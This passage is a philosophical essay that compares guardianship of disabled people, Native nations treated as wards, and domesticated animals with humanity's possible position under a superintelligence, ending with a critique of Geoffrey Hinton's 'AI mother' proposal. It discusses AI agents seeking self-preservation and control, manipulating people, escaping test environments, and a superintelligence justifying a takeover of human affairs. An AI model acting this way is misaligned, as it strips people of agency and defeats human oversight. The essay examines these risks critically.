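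The American statutes have other weaknesses. They typically require banks and doctors to accept a supporter's word, and protect them from being sued for doing so. Many of the statutes do not hold supporters to the standard of care that the law expects of people who manage others' affairs. A person can end the arrangement, but she may depend on the supporter too much to risk it, or be unable to produce the written notice her state requires. Kohn adds that people who need help with decisions often find it hard to recognize or report abuse. One woman with an intellectual disability told Kohn that she opposed such a law in her state because she expected doctors to stop listening to her unless she brought a supporter.

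Kohn still does not favor full guardianship. She would forbid courts to remove a right that someone can exercise with support. She would also fund more support and give supporters no legal powers of their own. Her approach seems better than either the American statutes or abolishing guardianship completely. A court could still decide for someone who cannot express any view about an operation, and the approach would have prevented the year that Hatch spent in group homes. But it would depend on judges applying a rule that many have been slow to apply.

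### Evidence on outcomes

According to Kohn, the only evidence in 2021 that supported decision-making could replace guardianship for people with intellectual disabilities came from a handful of pilot studies. Casey (2023) reviewed 81 papers on how adults with intellectual disabilities make everyday decisions. The adults said they wanted to make decisions and needed support to do so, while the relatives who cared for them worried about safety. But 69 of the papers were purely qualitative, so they provide much more evidence about what people experienced than about whether support improved their lives.

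More studies have measured outcomes in mental health care. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) reviewed 140 articles about people who had help planning their own treatment, for instance by writing a plan for their next crisis. The studies differed too much to combine into one estimate. Eight of 13 studies of general psychiatric symptoms found significant improvements, though two of these eight only compared patients before and after. Among studies with a control group, three of five found greater recovery, but only one of seven found a better quality of life, and none of six found less depression. Several trials were too small or had trouble delivering the help as planned. The review also included shared decision-making, in which a patient and a clinician decide together, so its results cannot show what happens when the patient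 has the final say.

Studies of guardianship itself have trouble separating its effects from the reasons people were placed under it. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* (2026) cites an analysis in which disabled Americans with guardians had 25 percent lower odds of having a job as a goal in their service plans. Without that goal, they cannot get help finding a job. Guardians may discourage people from working, but people who are less able to work may also be more likely to get guardians. Cash and Counseling avoided this problem by offering its allowances at random, but courts cannot place people under guardianship that way.

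The case for supported decision-making therefore rests more on what guardianship takes away than on measured gains in health or happiness. Someone who loses the right to choose her home and friends has lost something important even if her depression score stays the same.

### Wikler's threshold

People of ordinary ability decide who is competent, and they have set a standard that they themselves meet. The American philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what would happen if someone much more able set it. He first discussed the problem in *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses the standard term of the time, and returned to it in 2009, after philosophers had begun to discuss enhancing human intelligence.

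Most people think the state may stop someone with a serious intellectual disability from signing away her savings, because she doesn't understand what she would lose. But intelligence is a matter of degree, and the gap between a brilliant person's understanding of a contract and an average person's may be as large as the gap between the average person's and Hatch's. If greater understanding entitles the average person to overrule Hatch for her own good, it seems to entitle the brilliant person to overrule the average one.

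The natural reply is that competence means having *enough* ability. Once people can manage a household budget, being good at calculus doesn't make them more entitled to manage it. John Rawls called such a quality a range property and compared it to being inside a circle, since a point near the edge is no less inside than the centre. Average and brilliant people would then be equally competent, so neither would be entitled to overrule the other.

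Wikler next argues that how much ability is enough depends on how hard the tasks are, and that society sets much of the difficulty. Someone who copes well on a farm may not cope in New York City. If a society required contracts to be short and gave everyone a week to cancel them, more people would be competent to sign them. But the majority would lose some of the benefits of more complicated arrangements, which is largely why societies tend to set the difficulty to suit people of average ability.

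An enhanced majority could set the threshold to suit themselves. Their contracts, medicine and finance might be too complicated for any unenhanced person to follow. People of ordinary ability would then fall below the threshold without having become less intelligent, and the majority could restrict their liberty for the same reason people now give for restricting Hatch's. To object, they would have to claim a right to a society simple enough for them, a right they have not recognized in people with intellectual disabilities.

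Gentzel replies that classical liberalism allows the competent to restrict the liberty of the incompetent for their own good, but does not allow the enhanced to do this to people of normal ability. His reply needs a threshold of competence that stays fixed as society becomes more complicated. One candidate is the ability to form plans, understand broadly what one is doing and answer for it. A medieval farmer who woke up in modern London would still have this ability, even though she would fail at almost everything she tried. She would need someone to show her around, but it would be outrageous to give that person the power to choose her friends.

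A threshold this low would also protect Hatch, who had a job, plans and firm opinions about where she wanted to live. Anyone who wants to exclude her and still protect all people of ordinary ability must set the threshold between her abilities and theirs, and it is hard to find a reason for doing so other than convenience. The best version of Gentzel's reply therefore implies that much present guardianship is wrong.

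Even with a low threshold, there will be particular decisions that a person doesn't understand. In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum divide competence into two rights. One is the power to change what others may do to you, as a patient does when she consents to surgery. The other is a claim against paternalism. If the two have different grounds, someone who can't give valid consent to a complicated contract wouldn't be bound by it, but may still be entitled to run the rest of her life.

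### Ordinary humans beside a superintelligence

*Epistocratic Paternalism* suggests that taking charge of someone may be justified when her competence is low enough and the other party would make sufficiently better decisions. A superintelligence would meet the second condition for nearly every decision, so people's liberty would depend entirely on whether they were competent enough. If the threshold for competence were fixed, their liberty would be safe, because choosing a friend or a religion would require no more ability than it does now, however well a machine might choose for them.

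If the threshold for competence rises with the difficulty of life, humans would not be safe from guardianship, and the superintelligence might raise that threshold itself. It could redesign the economy for good reasons, find that nobody understood the result, and conclude that humans needed a guardian. A party that controls how hard the tasks are should not be able to use other people's failure at them to justify taking over.

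Some bioethicists also raise the threshold for competence as a decision becomes riskier, so that a patient needs more competence to refuse a life-saving operation than a flu jab. *Competence and Paternalism* (DeMarco, 2002) argues against this sliding scale. Whatever its merits in a hospital, the scale would be dangerous under a superintelligence, because humans would keep the small decisions and lose the most important ones, such as whether to go on living under the superintelligence.

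In Wikler's argument, whether someone can cope depends on their ability and the difficulty of the task, and supported decision-making adds help as a third factor. Human societies have often refused to simplify their institutions or pay for good supporters because of the cost. A superintelligence could presumably explain a contract to anyone, at whatever length they needed, for almost nothing, so it would have much less excuse than a county court for deciding in their place. The same ability would make it the supporter Kohn has most reason to fear, since it could know exactly when to raise a subject and when to drop it. The UN committee wants people to be able to change supporters at any time and outsiders to be able to challenge what a supporter does, but both safeguards assume that other competent supporters exist.

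### Native nations as wards

Liberals have applied thresholds of competence to whole peoples as well. In *On Liberty* (1859) John Stuart Mill restricted his principle of liberty to adults "in the maturity of their faculties", and accepted despotism over "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. By then the US Supreme Court had been comparing Native nations to wards for almost thirty years.

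In the 1820s the Cherokee Nation had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper printed partly in its own script. Georgia wanted its land, declared Cherokee law void and extended state law over the territory. The Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop this. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that most of the judges accepted that the Cherokee were a distinct political society "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself". But he called Native nations "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". He concluded that the Cherokee were not a foreign state, so the court could not hear their case.

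Hatch's judge at least heard six days of evidence and argument about how she lived before he made his final order. Marshall conceded that the Cherokee could govern themselves but still called them wards, because they relied on the United States for protection. They did so under treaties, as small countries have often relied on large ones. Marshall inferred wardship from dependence without finding them incompetent, and the immediate effect was that the Cherokee could not sue.

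Later judges justified guardianship by pointing to dependence that the guardian had produced. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886) the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to try Native people for serious crimes on reservations. It called the tribes wards of the nation, dependent on the United States largely for their daily food, and admitted that their weakness was largely due to the federal government's dealings with them. It still held that this weakness gave the government a duty to protect them and a power to rule them. The government had taken the land these peoples had lived off, much as Wikler's enhanced majority makes life too hard for others and then takes charge of them.

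The political philosopher Iris Marion Young rejected the ideal behind the claim that the Cherokee were independent and should have been left alone. In *Two Concepts of Self-Determination* (2001), she criticized the view that a people governs itself when it has a territory in which no outsider may interfere. Peoples live mixed together, trade with one another and share rivers and air, so what one does inside its borders often affects others. A rule of non-interference also does not protect a weak people from a stronger neighbour that can ruin it without crossing the border.

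Young drew instead on feminist accounts of relational autonomy and on the idea of freedom as the absence of domination. She argued that a self-determining people has a presumptive right to run its own affairs. Outsiders affected by its decisions may make claims on it, and the parties should settle these claims in shared institutions where each has a real say and none can dictate to the others. One of her examples was a small band of Goshute in Utah that offered to store nuclear waste on its reservation over the state's objections. She argued that the people of Utah were entitled to a hearing because the waste could harm them, but that this did not entitle the state to govern the Goshute.

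Young's account explains what was wrong with calling the Cherokee wards, and it doesn't require them to have been self-sufficient. They needed federal protection against Georgia, and the United States had needed Cherokee soldiers, who fought beside Andrew Jackson in the Creek War of 1813–14. The wrong was that the United States set the terms of the relationship, judged disputes about them and could take Cherokee land, while the Cherokee had no vote in Congress and, after 1831, no way to bring their own case before the Supreme Court.

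Shared institutions also have to be able to restrain the stronger side. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Chief Justice Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, and that a weaker nation does not give up self-government by accepting a stronger one's protection. Georgia ignored the ruling on Cherokee sovereignty, and President Jackson did nothing to uphold it. In 1838 federal troops began driving the Cherokee west, and thousands died.

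## Domesticated animals as a dependent species

The United States made Native peoples dependent by taking the land they lived off. Animal breeders went further and changed the animals themselves. Over thousands of years, people have bred dogs, cows, chickens and other animals to be tame and useful, and many of them can no longer feed or protect themselves. They are the only case so far of a more capable species breeding whole populations to depend on it for survival.

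*Pets and Power* (Healey, 2025) reports that people in the United Kingdom kept 10.6 million dogs and 10.8 million cats in 2024. An owner decides what a pet eats, where it sleeps, whether it meets other animals, whether it has young and often when it dies. Even kind owners make these decisions, so pets are a good test of whether kindness is enough to keep dependence from being degrading.

### Francione's case against breeding

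In *Animal Rights and Domesticated Nonhumans*, a 2007 essay on his website Abolitionist Approach, the American law professor Gary Francione argues that people should look after the domesticated animals now alive but breed no more of them. He and his partner lived with five rescued dogs and loved them. Yet he would not let the last two dogs in the world breed, even if he could guarantee every puppy a home as good as his own.

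Francione objects partly to the law, under which a dog is property. An American owner may treat a dog as one of the family or chain it in the yard as a guard dog with minimal food and no affection. But Francione would still end the breeding even if the law required people to treat dogs like children. Children normally grow up and take their place in human society, he says, but dogs and cats stay for life in "a netherworld of vulnerability", belonging fully neither to the wild nor to the human world. Breeders have also made them compliant and given some of them bodies that harm them. One of his own dogs is blind and deaf because breeders mate grey shelties to get white puppies, which sell for more.

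### Donaldson and Kymlicka's reply

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, Canadian writers on political theory, answered Francione in their book *Zoopolis* (2011). They agree with him that animals have rights to life and liberty, that people should stop farming them for meat, and that domestication was an injustice, but they disagree with him about what people owe domesticated animals now.

*Zoopolis* first denies that dependence is undignified, as Kittay does of her daughter's dependence. Bailey's (2013) review, which has the same title, quotes the book's example of a dog who paws his dinner bowl. Someone who despises dependence will see a servile animal begging, while someone who doesn't will see an individual who knows what he wants and how to get it.

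Donaldson and Kymlicka also think Francione exaggerates the independence of other animals. Wild animals often depend on one kind of habitat and die if it changes. They therefore ask how specific an animal's dependence is and how far the animal can adapt. A pet hamster depends on particular people and can do little if they neglect it. City raccoons live off human rubbish, but they find ways into each new design of bin.

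Francione holds that lifelong dependence is a good enough reason for domesticated animals to die out. Donaldson and Kymlicka call this view "morally perverse" because the same reasoning would insult disabled people who need lifelong care.

Finally, they argue that animals can have what disability theorists call dependent agency, in which someone shows what they want and others who know them well interpret it and help them get it. A human example is Sesha Kittay guiding her cup while her mother keeps a hand on it. Anita Silvers, the critic of care ethics, worked on this idea with the philosopher Leslie Francis.

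Bailey explains that Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguish small choices within a relationship from the larger choice of whether to have the relationship at all. Research on farm animals usually concerns the small choices. For example, a scientist may measure stress hormones to find out whether pigs do better in pens or stalls, after someone has already decided to slaughter them for meat. Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, would rather find out whether the pigs want contact with people at all. They suggest giving animals safe ways to live partly apart from humans and watching what they do. They expect most horses to choose less human company and many dogs to choose more.

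A dog's choice would be hard to interpret, because breeders have long selected dogs for their attachment to people. The guardian who shapes Daniel's preferences raises the same problem, but breeders shape a dog's preferences before he is born, and he cannot look back on this and object. The preference is still the dog's own, and he would be miserable if people ignored it, so it is a good guide to how to treat him. It is a poor reason for breeding another dog with the same preference.

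### What citizenship adds to kindness

Two oxen called Bill and Lou ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. Then Lou injured his leg, and Bill would not work with a new partner. The college decided to kill them and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. An animal sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college refused because in retirement they would keep eating and emitting greenhouse gases without doing work that would otherwise need a tractor.

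According to Kymlicka and Donaldson, students and handlers were fond of the oxen. But the oxen had no claim to anything once they stopped being useful. Citizenship would have given them such a claim. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that citizens have a right to live in a country, their interests count when the country decides what is good for the public, and they take part in shaping its rules. Children and people with severe cognitive disabilities have the right to live there and to have their interests counted, whether or not they can vote.

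Citizenship would have given Bill and Lou safe working conditions, health care, a retirement and protection in emergencies. During Hurricane Katrina, officials told New Orleans residents to evacuate without their pets, and many refused to go. Federal law now requires emergency services to be ready to rescue companion animals, but not farm animals. Citizens also have duties, so people could train dogs not to bite and let sheep graze around solar panels if the work suited the sheep.

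The college also claimed to know what the oxen wanted, saying that a move to the sanctuary would be too stressful for them. Kymlicka and Donaldson rightly dismiss this as self-serving, but they also read a lot into Bill's behaviour when they take it as a wish to retire with Lou. He may simply have disliked the new ox. To exercise agency, dependent animals need real alternatives and interpreters who gain nothing from the answer. Somebody could have given Bill access to both the plough and the pasture and seen which he chose.

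### The dispute over ending breeding

Donaldson and Kymlicka compare domesticated animals to freed slaves, who were owed citizenship in the country that had enslaved them, not passage to Africa. In *Is the Domestication of Animals Morally Justifiable?*, a later essay on his website, Francione replies that a freed slave can run her own life, whereas a dog without an owner still needs one. He also denies that he insults disabled people, because nobody designed their dependence and they keep rights that they can enforce if it becomes harmful. Breeders, he says, deliberately made animals dependent to make them submissive. He asks why, if that is acceptable, we should not also create permanently dependent humans to keep us company or do the housework.

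This is a good question, but it concerns more than dependence, because the imagined humans would also be designed to be servants. Parents who knowingly have a child who will need lifelong care are not doing the same thing. Francione's argument is strongest against making others need you so that you can control them. His claim that life with humans can never be "natural" for a dog adds little to his argument.

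Donaldson and Kymlicka partly agree. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), they write that dependence is not demeaning but that inducing it, as domestication did, is wrong. They therefore need to explain why it is permissible to keep breeding dependent animals. The comparison with freed slaves doesn't explain this, because deporting freed people would have harmed them, whereas a puppy that is never bred cannot be harmed. Ending breeding would place some burden on living animals, since people would have to sterilize them or keep them apart. But as Healey and Pepper (2025) point out in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, people who live with companion animals always control the animals' reproduction anyway.

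Another argument for ending breeding appeals to animals' vulnerability rather than their dignity. Even a dog with full citizenship could not report a cruel owner, and a kind owner might misunderstand the dog for years. Outsiders could detect the cruelty or misunderstanding only by constantly watching people's homes. Better conditions would let some animals live more independently, but those who still needed constant care would be the most at risk. Trying to avoid creating more animals in that position does not require despising those already in it, just as people try to prevent spinal injuries without despising those who have them. The argument weakens as protection improves, and many dogs seem to have good lives despite the risks. It supports breeding no more animals than good homes can take, but it is less convincing as a case for extinction.

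People often justify their power over pets by saying that pets need to be controlled. Healey and Pepper argue that this need cannot justify owning pets when people create it by continuing to breed animals that need owners. In their example, Anna wants to give orders, so she pushes a child into a pond, knowing that only she can organize the rescue. The bystanders have to obey her to save the child, but she has no legitimate claim to her power because she caused the need for it. The US Supreme Court made the same mistake in *Kagama* when it based federal power over Native nations on their dependence, which the government had largely caused.

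Pushing a child into a pond is obviously wrong, but whether breeding dogs is wrong is the point in dispute. Healey and Pepper therefore also need their other two complaints, that keeping pets denies animals control over their own bodies and surroundings and that it exposes them to needless danger. They cite the political theorist Robert Goodin, who thought dependence most dangerous when power is unequal, the weaker party needs something vital, only the stronger party can supply it, and the stronger party may withhold it at will. Pets usually meet all four conditions.

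Parents also create dependent beings, but Healey and Pepper argue that whatever gives people a right to have children doesn't obviously give them a right to breed animals, and that good parents try to make their children independent. The second argument would not help Sesha's parents, who could never have made her independent, but the first would. Healey accepts taking in rescued animals, but compares this to rescuing people from a disaster, which is no reason to let the disaster happen again.

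*Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination* argues that legal rights alone would not free animals from domination. Sesha cannot control her carers either, but the people who oversee those carers belong to her own species and may one day need care themselves. An animal's owner, inspector and judge are all human, so they will never be in the animal's position.

Donaldson and Kymlicka make the stronger argument about dignity, and their proposals would greatly improve the lives of animals that already exist. But a duty to care for dependent animals does not require us to keep breeding them.

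### Citizens who cannot answer for what they do

Grandjean (2014), in *Political Animals?*, objects that citizens must answer for their conduct, which animals cannot do. *Zoopolis* denies cats any right to food that involves killing other animals, and Grandjean asks whether a cat that catches a mouse would then be a criminal. He argues that giving animals duties they cannot understand would do them violence, and that citizenship without duties would be meaningless.

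Kymlicka and Donaldson reply that citizens mostly follow rules out of habit, and that animals can do this too. Dogs learn not to bother strangers in the park, and the oxen Bill and Lou were careful not to crush the students. If citizenship required people to reflect on the rules and defend them, many humans would not qualify. But an ox can be careful without being accountable, and nobody would hold Bill responsible for stepping on someone's foot.

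Hooley (2018), in *Political Agency, Citizenship, and Non-human Animals*, separates citizenship as membership from citizenship as responsible political agency. He thinks domesticated animals have only the first. This answers Grandjean, but it leaves the animals permanently under rules that others make, because they can never take responsibility for those rules. Their position is close to that of a ward with good legal protection. Humans under a superintelligence could take responsibility, so membership alone would give them a smaller role than they were capable of.

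### Humans in the animals' place

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has claimed that humans under a friendly superintelligence would be its pets. At first, they would be more like wild animals, since nobody would have bred them to need a keeper. Donaldson and Kymlicka oppose managing wild animals' whole lives to save them from predators and hunger, because doing so would turn nature into a zoo and make the animals dependent. They accept brief interference, such as holding a drunk back from a cliff. They also note that some countries have murder rates almost 100 times those of others, yet nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make Hondurans safer. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could not justify taking over human affairs just by showing that people would live longer.

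The comparison with pets might fit better after many generations, but humans would probably still remember ruling themselves and have a concept of status, and dogs have neither. This would make dependence feel worse to humans than it does to dogs, though it leaves open whether it would also be worse.

The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane holds that animals have no interest in freedom for its own sake, because they cannot form and revise a plan for their lives. If he is right, control may harm a contented human but need not harm a contented dog. Healey and Pepper think that control over one's own body and surroundings is good for any creature that acts on its preferences. They borrow an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, that adults have a right to a third chocolate bar even if it is bad for them and serves no plan. *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011), an essay from the National Humanities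 Center, likewise treats freedom from another's control as part of a good life. On this view, dogs also lose something when they are controlled, but humans would lose their plans as well. On either view, being controlled is worse for humans, whether or not they mind it. The same is not true of being fed, as Harriet McBryde Johnson's mornings showed.

Memory mostly affects how the loss feels. Suppose the superintelligence erased every record of human self-rule, and people stopped missing it. They could still make plans, and the superintelligence would still make the important decisions for them. They would also have lost their best evidence that people can live differently.

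Having a concept of status both harms and helps people. Some of the humiliation would come from believing that needing help lowers a person, and people could give up that belief without changing how they lived. But the concept also lets them recognize and object when someone treats them as inferiors. Bill could refuse to pull the plough with another ox, but he could not tell the college that it had no right to decide whether he lived.

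A superintelligence might breed humans who were as trusting as dogs and had no wish to govern themselves. They would feel no humiliation, and they would not have lost the ability to live independently, because they would never have had it, just as a pug never had a wolf's ability to survive in the wild. But the superintelligence would have acted wrongly by making people who needed it and did not question it, and whose need and contentment it could then cite as reasons to rule them.

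## Hinton's proposal that AI should mother humanity

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks our best hope is for a superintelligence to care for us as a mother cares for her baby. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he told the Ai4 conference on 12 August 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

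Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, because both would help it with almost any task. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton also thinks companies are wrong to try to keep such systems submissive, because a superintelligence might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He therefore argues that developers should build AI that cares about people and doesn't want to get rid of them.

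### The mother and the baby

Hinton looked for cases in which a much less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and could think only of a baby and its mother. He explained the idea in an interview that Zhao (2025) transcribes in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Evolution has strongly shaped how mothers respond to their babies. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she genuinely cares about it. Developers would have to build an AI that likewise cared more about people than about itself. Hinton admits he doesn't know how to do this.

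A superintelligence could presumably rewrite its own code, so Hinton has to explain why it wouldn't delete its concern for people. He says that most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off because they know it would be bad for the baby, and that an AI that already cared about people would refuse for the same reason. If some AI mothers became harmful anyway, he expects the others to restrain them, since humans could not.

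Hinton has repeated the proposal many times. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he said in a January lecture in Hobart, Australia, that he wanted the AI's main goal to be helping humans realize their full potential. Later that month, it reports, he conceded at Queen's University in Canada that his proposal "is not very good". On 23 October 2026 he gave the Vienna Gödel Lecture, *Is AI Like us and will it like us?* TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) had announced that he would reframe the problem of living alongside superintelligent AI. According to Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), he again argued for a motherly AI in the lecture.

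A baby has only weak control over its mother. Its cry brings her, but she decides whether it is hungry or tired and chooses its food, bedtime and home. Harriet McBryde Johnson had far more control over her assistant. If Hinton's plan worked, people could count on the superintelligence's attention without having any say in what it did.

Hinton's example of a mother and her baby is also less unusual than he suggests. A man with advanced dementia can shape his daughter's whole day, although she is far more capable. The psychologist Alison Gopnik gives similar cases in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* (2023), including a husband caring for a wife with Alzheimer's. These cases help Hinton because they give him other models to choose from.

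His argument that a mother would not switch off her instinct applies equally to a mother with bad ideas about care. If she sincerely believed her son should never leave home, she would, for his sake, refuse to give up that belief. Developers would therefore have to give the AI the right idea of care at the start or build it to accept correction.

### Can a machine care?

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran (2026) agrees in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* and adds that a machine that only simulated caring might stop when its incentives changed.

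Hinton can draw a partial reply from Gopnik's account of the biology. The mechanisms that make mammalian mothers put their young first also support care by fathers, mates and unrelated adults. Human fathers and grandparents go through similar bodily changes when they actively look after babies. In her view, people come to love others by looking after them, not the other way round. So care doesn't require having given birth, but all these carers have bodies and hormones, which computers lack.

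For human survival, Hinton's proposal requires only a machine that reliably acts as a caring person would. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes writers who share Thagard's doubts but find an attentive AI easier to imagine than a maternal one. An attentive machine that felt nothing could still keep people alive, though they might miss being loved.

Balogh has tried to build such behaviour on a very small scale. In a simulated world, people get thirsty and ask for water. A neural network can bring it, replace poisoned water with clean, or carry on with a task that earns it a reward. A learned measure of harm blocks actions that would lead to avoidable harm, however large the reward. In a version where the network also had to speak to people, it caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. Balogh proves that a weaker mechanism, which only scales down the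 value of harmful actions, fails once the network's reward is large enough.

This supports Hinton's claim that a system can become more capable without becoming less caring, though only in a tiny world and with the veto protected. Balogh has no general result on Hinton's other claim, that the network would choose to keep the veto. The only harms counted are drinking poisoned water and waiting too long for a drink, so a network that brought everyone water for ever would score perfectly, even if people forgot how to fetch their own.

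Some critics deny that AI is a being that could mother anyone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that researchers are making "interactive fiction", not beings (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). Gopnik called language models "cultural technologies" like writing and libraries (quoted in Willison, 2025). On that view, depending on AI would be more like depending on a library than on a parent. But a library doesn't pursue goals, and at the Ai4 conference in August 2026 Hinton could point to AI agents that had escaped their developers' test environments.

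A more practical objection is that companies would build the mother. Natural selection favoured mothers whose babies survived, but companies do well when customers keep using their products. Pery argues in *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Developers To Give The Technology “Motherly Instincts”* that the market rewards capturing people's attention, not caring for them. He wants the law to give AI companies duties of loyalty and care towards their users. Hinton largely agrees about the incentives. In May 2026 he told an audience in New York that the race to build the smartest AI would probably produce beings that "aren't nice" to us.

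### What mothering involves

In *Maternal Thinking* (1989), the philosopher Sara Ruddick described mothering as a kind of work and counted anyone who takes it on as a mother, including men. The work has three aims: to keep the child alive, to foster its growth, and to raise it to be someone the mother's social group will accept. These aims often conflict, as when climbing a tree would help a child grow but could also injure it.

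Ruddick also doubted that feelings alone keep a baby safe. She describes an exhausted young mother who imagined killing her crying baby, then spent the night riding city buses with it because she thought the baby would be safer if they were not alone. This mother couldn't bear the crying either, but it made her want to silence the baby as well as comfort it. Her judgement and the presence of other people protected the baby. Hinton mentioned at Ai4 that mothers are also under social pressure to care for their babies. A superintelligence would face such pressure only from other AIs, if at all.

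Gopnik told Early Childhood Matters (2025) that caregiving isn't an "automatic, instinctual thing". She thinks a parent's task is to turn someone who cannot make their own decisions into someone who can. Parents pass on their values, but they also give children a safe place to experiment and to reject those values. When someone will always need care, the carer has to balance responsibility for their welfare against respect for their autonomy. A carer may help someone get what they need to pursue their goals even when she sees that those goals conflict with her own.

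Gopnik has applied this to AI with the roles reversed, suggesting in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that humans may one day have to raise autonomous machines and help them form their own goals. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise argues that humans should gradually reduce their control as an AI develops. If good parents do this, an AI mother would also have a duty to help people form their own goals and to gradually reduce its control over them.

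In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), Brian Christian, who writes about computer science, asks how close AI has come to care. In early systems, a programmer specified a numerical reward and the machine pursued it, like a subordinate following incentives. Later systems inferred a person's goal from their behaviour and adopted it. Newer ones learn from people's judgements about which of two results is better. Christian sees this as progress towards care, since the stronger party takes on the weaker party's goals. But a machine that simply adopted a compulsive gambler's goals would help him gamble.

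Christian uses two stories to show what is missing. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in small rooms where a machine meets all their needs. The machine destroys babies who seem likely to grow strong, because they would be unhappy living this way. One woman, Vashti, has grown so used to the machine that she cannot give her son the understanding he wants. In Ray Bradbury's *The Veldt* (1950), a father takes away an automatic picture painter so that his son will learn to paint, but the boy only wants to "look and listen and smell". Christian concludes that true care must empower people to care for one another and to stop needing care.

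### The feminist objection

Boran calls Hinton's image sexist, though perhaps not intentionally so. She says it assumes that care is feminine, that women naturally sacrifice themselves, and that a mother will take responsibility for what others have done. She sees a familiar pattern in which men build something dangerous and then imagine a woman making it safe. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* adds that "maternal instinct" is partly a myth, since many women bond with their babies over time rather than immediately.

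Hinton criticizes the technology executives who picture AI as a clever female assistant who does the work while they take the credit. But his alternative is still a woman who puts everyone else first. Ruddick's definition would let him speak of parents or carers instead and keep the rest of his argument, because the work she describes doesn't depend on anyone's sex.

Boran would prefer governance and accountability to AI mothers. Both are worth having while people can still enforce them. But Hinton is asking what would protect people once they can't, so Boran would need to show that people can keep the power to enforce them. Changing "mother" to "parent" still leaves humans in the position of babies.

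### Permanence and infantilization

The day after Hinton's 2025 speech, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that his proposal was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should let go of their dignity. If she means that people lose their dignity by being mothered, Sesha Kittay's life is a good reason to disagree. Li's point about agency is harder to answer, because most adults can do things for themselves that Sesha cannot. Her mother keeps a hand on the cup, for example, because Sesha cannot put it down.

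People might object to lifelong mothering because it never ends or because it treats capable adults as if they were incapable. These objections are easy to confuse because ordinary mothering ends at about the time a child becomes capable. Some cases from earlier sections raise only one of them.

| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Care fits what the person can do | A baby with a good mother | Sesha Kittay with good carers |
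| Care treats a capable person as incapable | Jenny Hatch's year in group homes | The permanent guardianship that Hatch's mother and stepfather asked for |

Hatch's treatment was wrong even though it lasted only a year, and Sesha's lifelong treatment isn't wrong. So the basic wrong is infantilization, though permanence makes it worse. Hinton himself says that a mother whose disabled child will never be as clever as she is still wants the child to do as well as possible. His remark supports lifelong care, but a mother who did everything for a child who could learn to do some of it would not meet the standard it sets.

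Permanence still matters, because people's abilities change. Spoon-feeding suits a baby of eight months, but a mother who still spoon-fed her healthy son at fifteen would be infantilizing him, even though her behaviour hadn't changed. A lifelong carer therefore has to keep checking what the person can do. Good carers do this for Sesha too, because she might be able to do more than they expect.

A carer can also produce the incapacity that seems to justify the care, as the United States did with Native nations. If an AI ran everything for two hundred years and taught people nothing, they might by then be unable to manage without it, and its care would fit what they could do. We should still say that it had wronged them. The test therefore has to consider both what people can do now and what they could learn to do with reasonable help. Sesha's carers pass this stricter test, and Forster's machine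 fails it.

Hinton might reply that adults would be infants beside a superintelligence. In Hobart he said that the gap between it and us would be at least as large as the gap between an adult and a three-year-old. But a mother controls her three-year-old because the child can't yet foresee danger or plan far ahead, not because the mother is cleverer. Her authority ends when the child grows up, even if she is still much cleverer than her daughter. The comparison fits manipulation better, because a large enough gap might make adults as easy to bribe or persuade as small children. That is a reason for the AI to be very careful about how it influences people, but it doesn't give the AI a right to run their lives.

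A better model than a mother might be a grown daughter who looks after her elderly father. She may be stronger and quicker than he is, and he may depend on her completely, but she isn't there to bring him up, because he has a history, settled values and a home he arranged before she was born. The comparison also fits the order of events, since people will have made the AI. But humanity's abilities need not decline, whereas an old man's usually do even with good care. A caring AI would therefore have to combine the daughter's respect for the life her father has made with a teacher's interest in what people could still become.

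### What a caring AI would have to do

Hinton's first concern, keeping people alive, is also Ruddick's first aim. In his Hobart lecture, he added her second, growth. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how easily help can fail to produce growth. Researchers gave some of nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey access to GPT-4, an AI model, while they practised mathematics. Students with the ordinary version solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on an exam taken without it. A second version gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. Students with this version solved 127 percent more practice problems correctly than students without AI, and did about as well as them on the exam.

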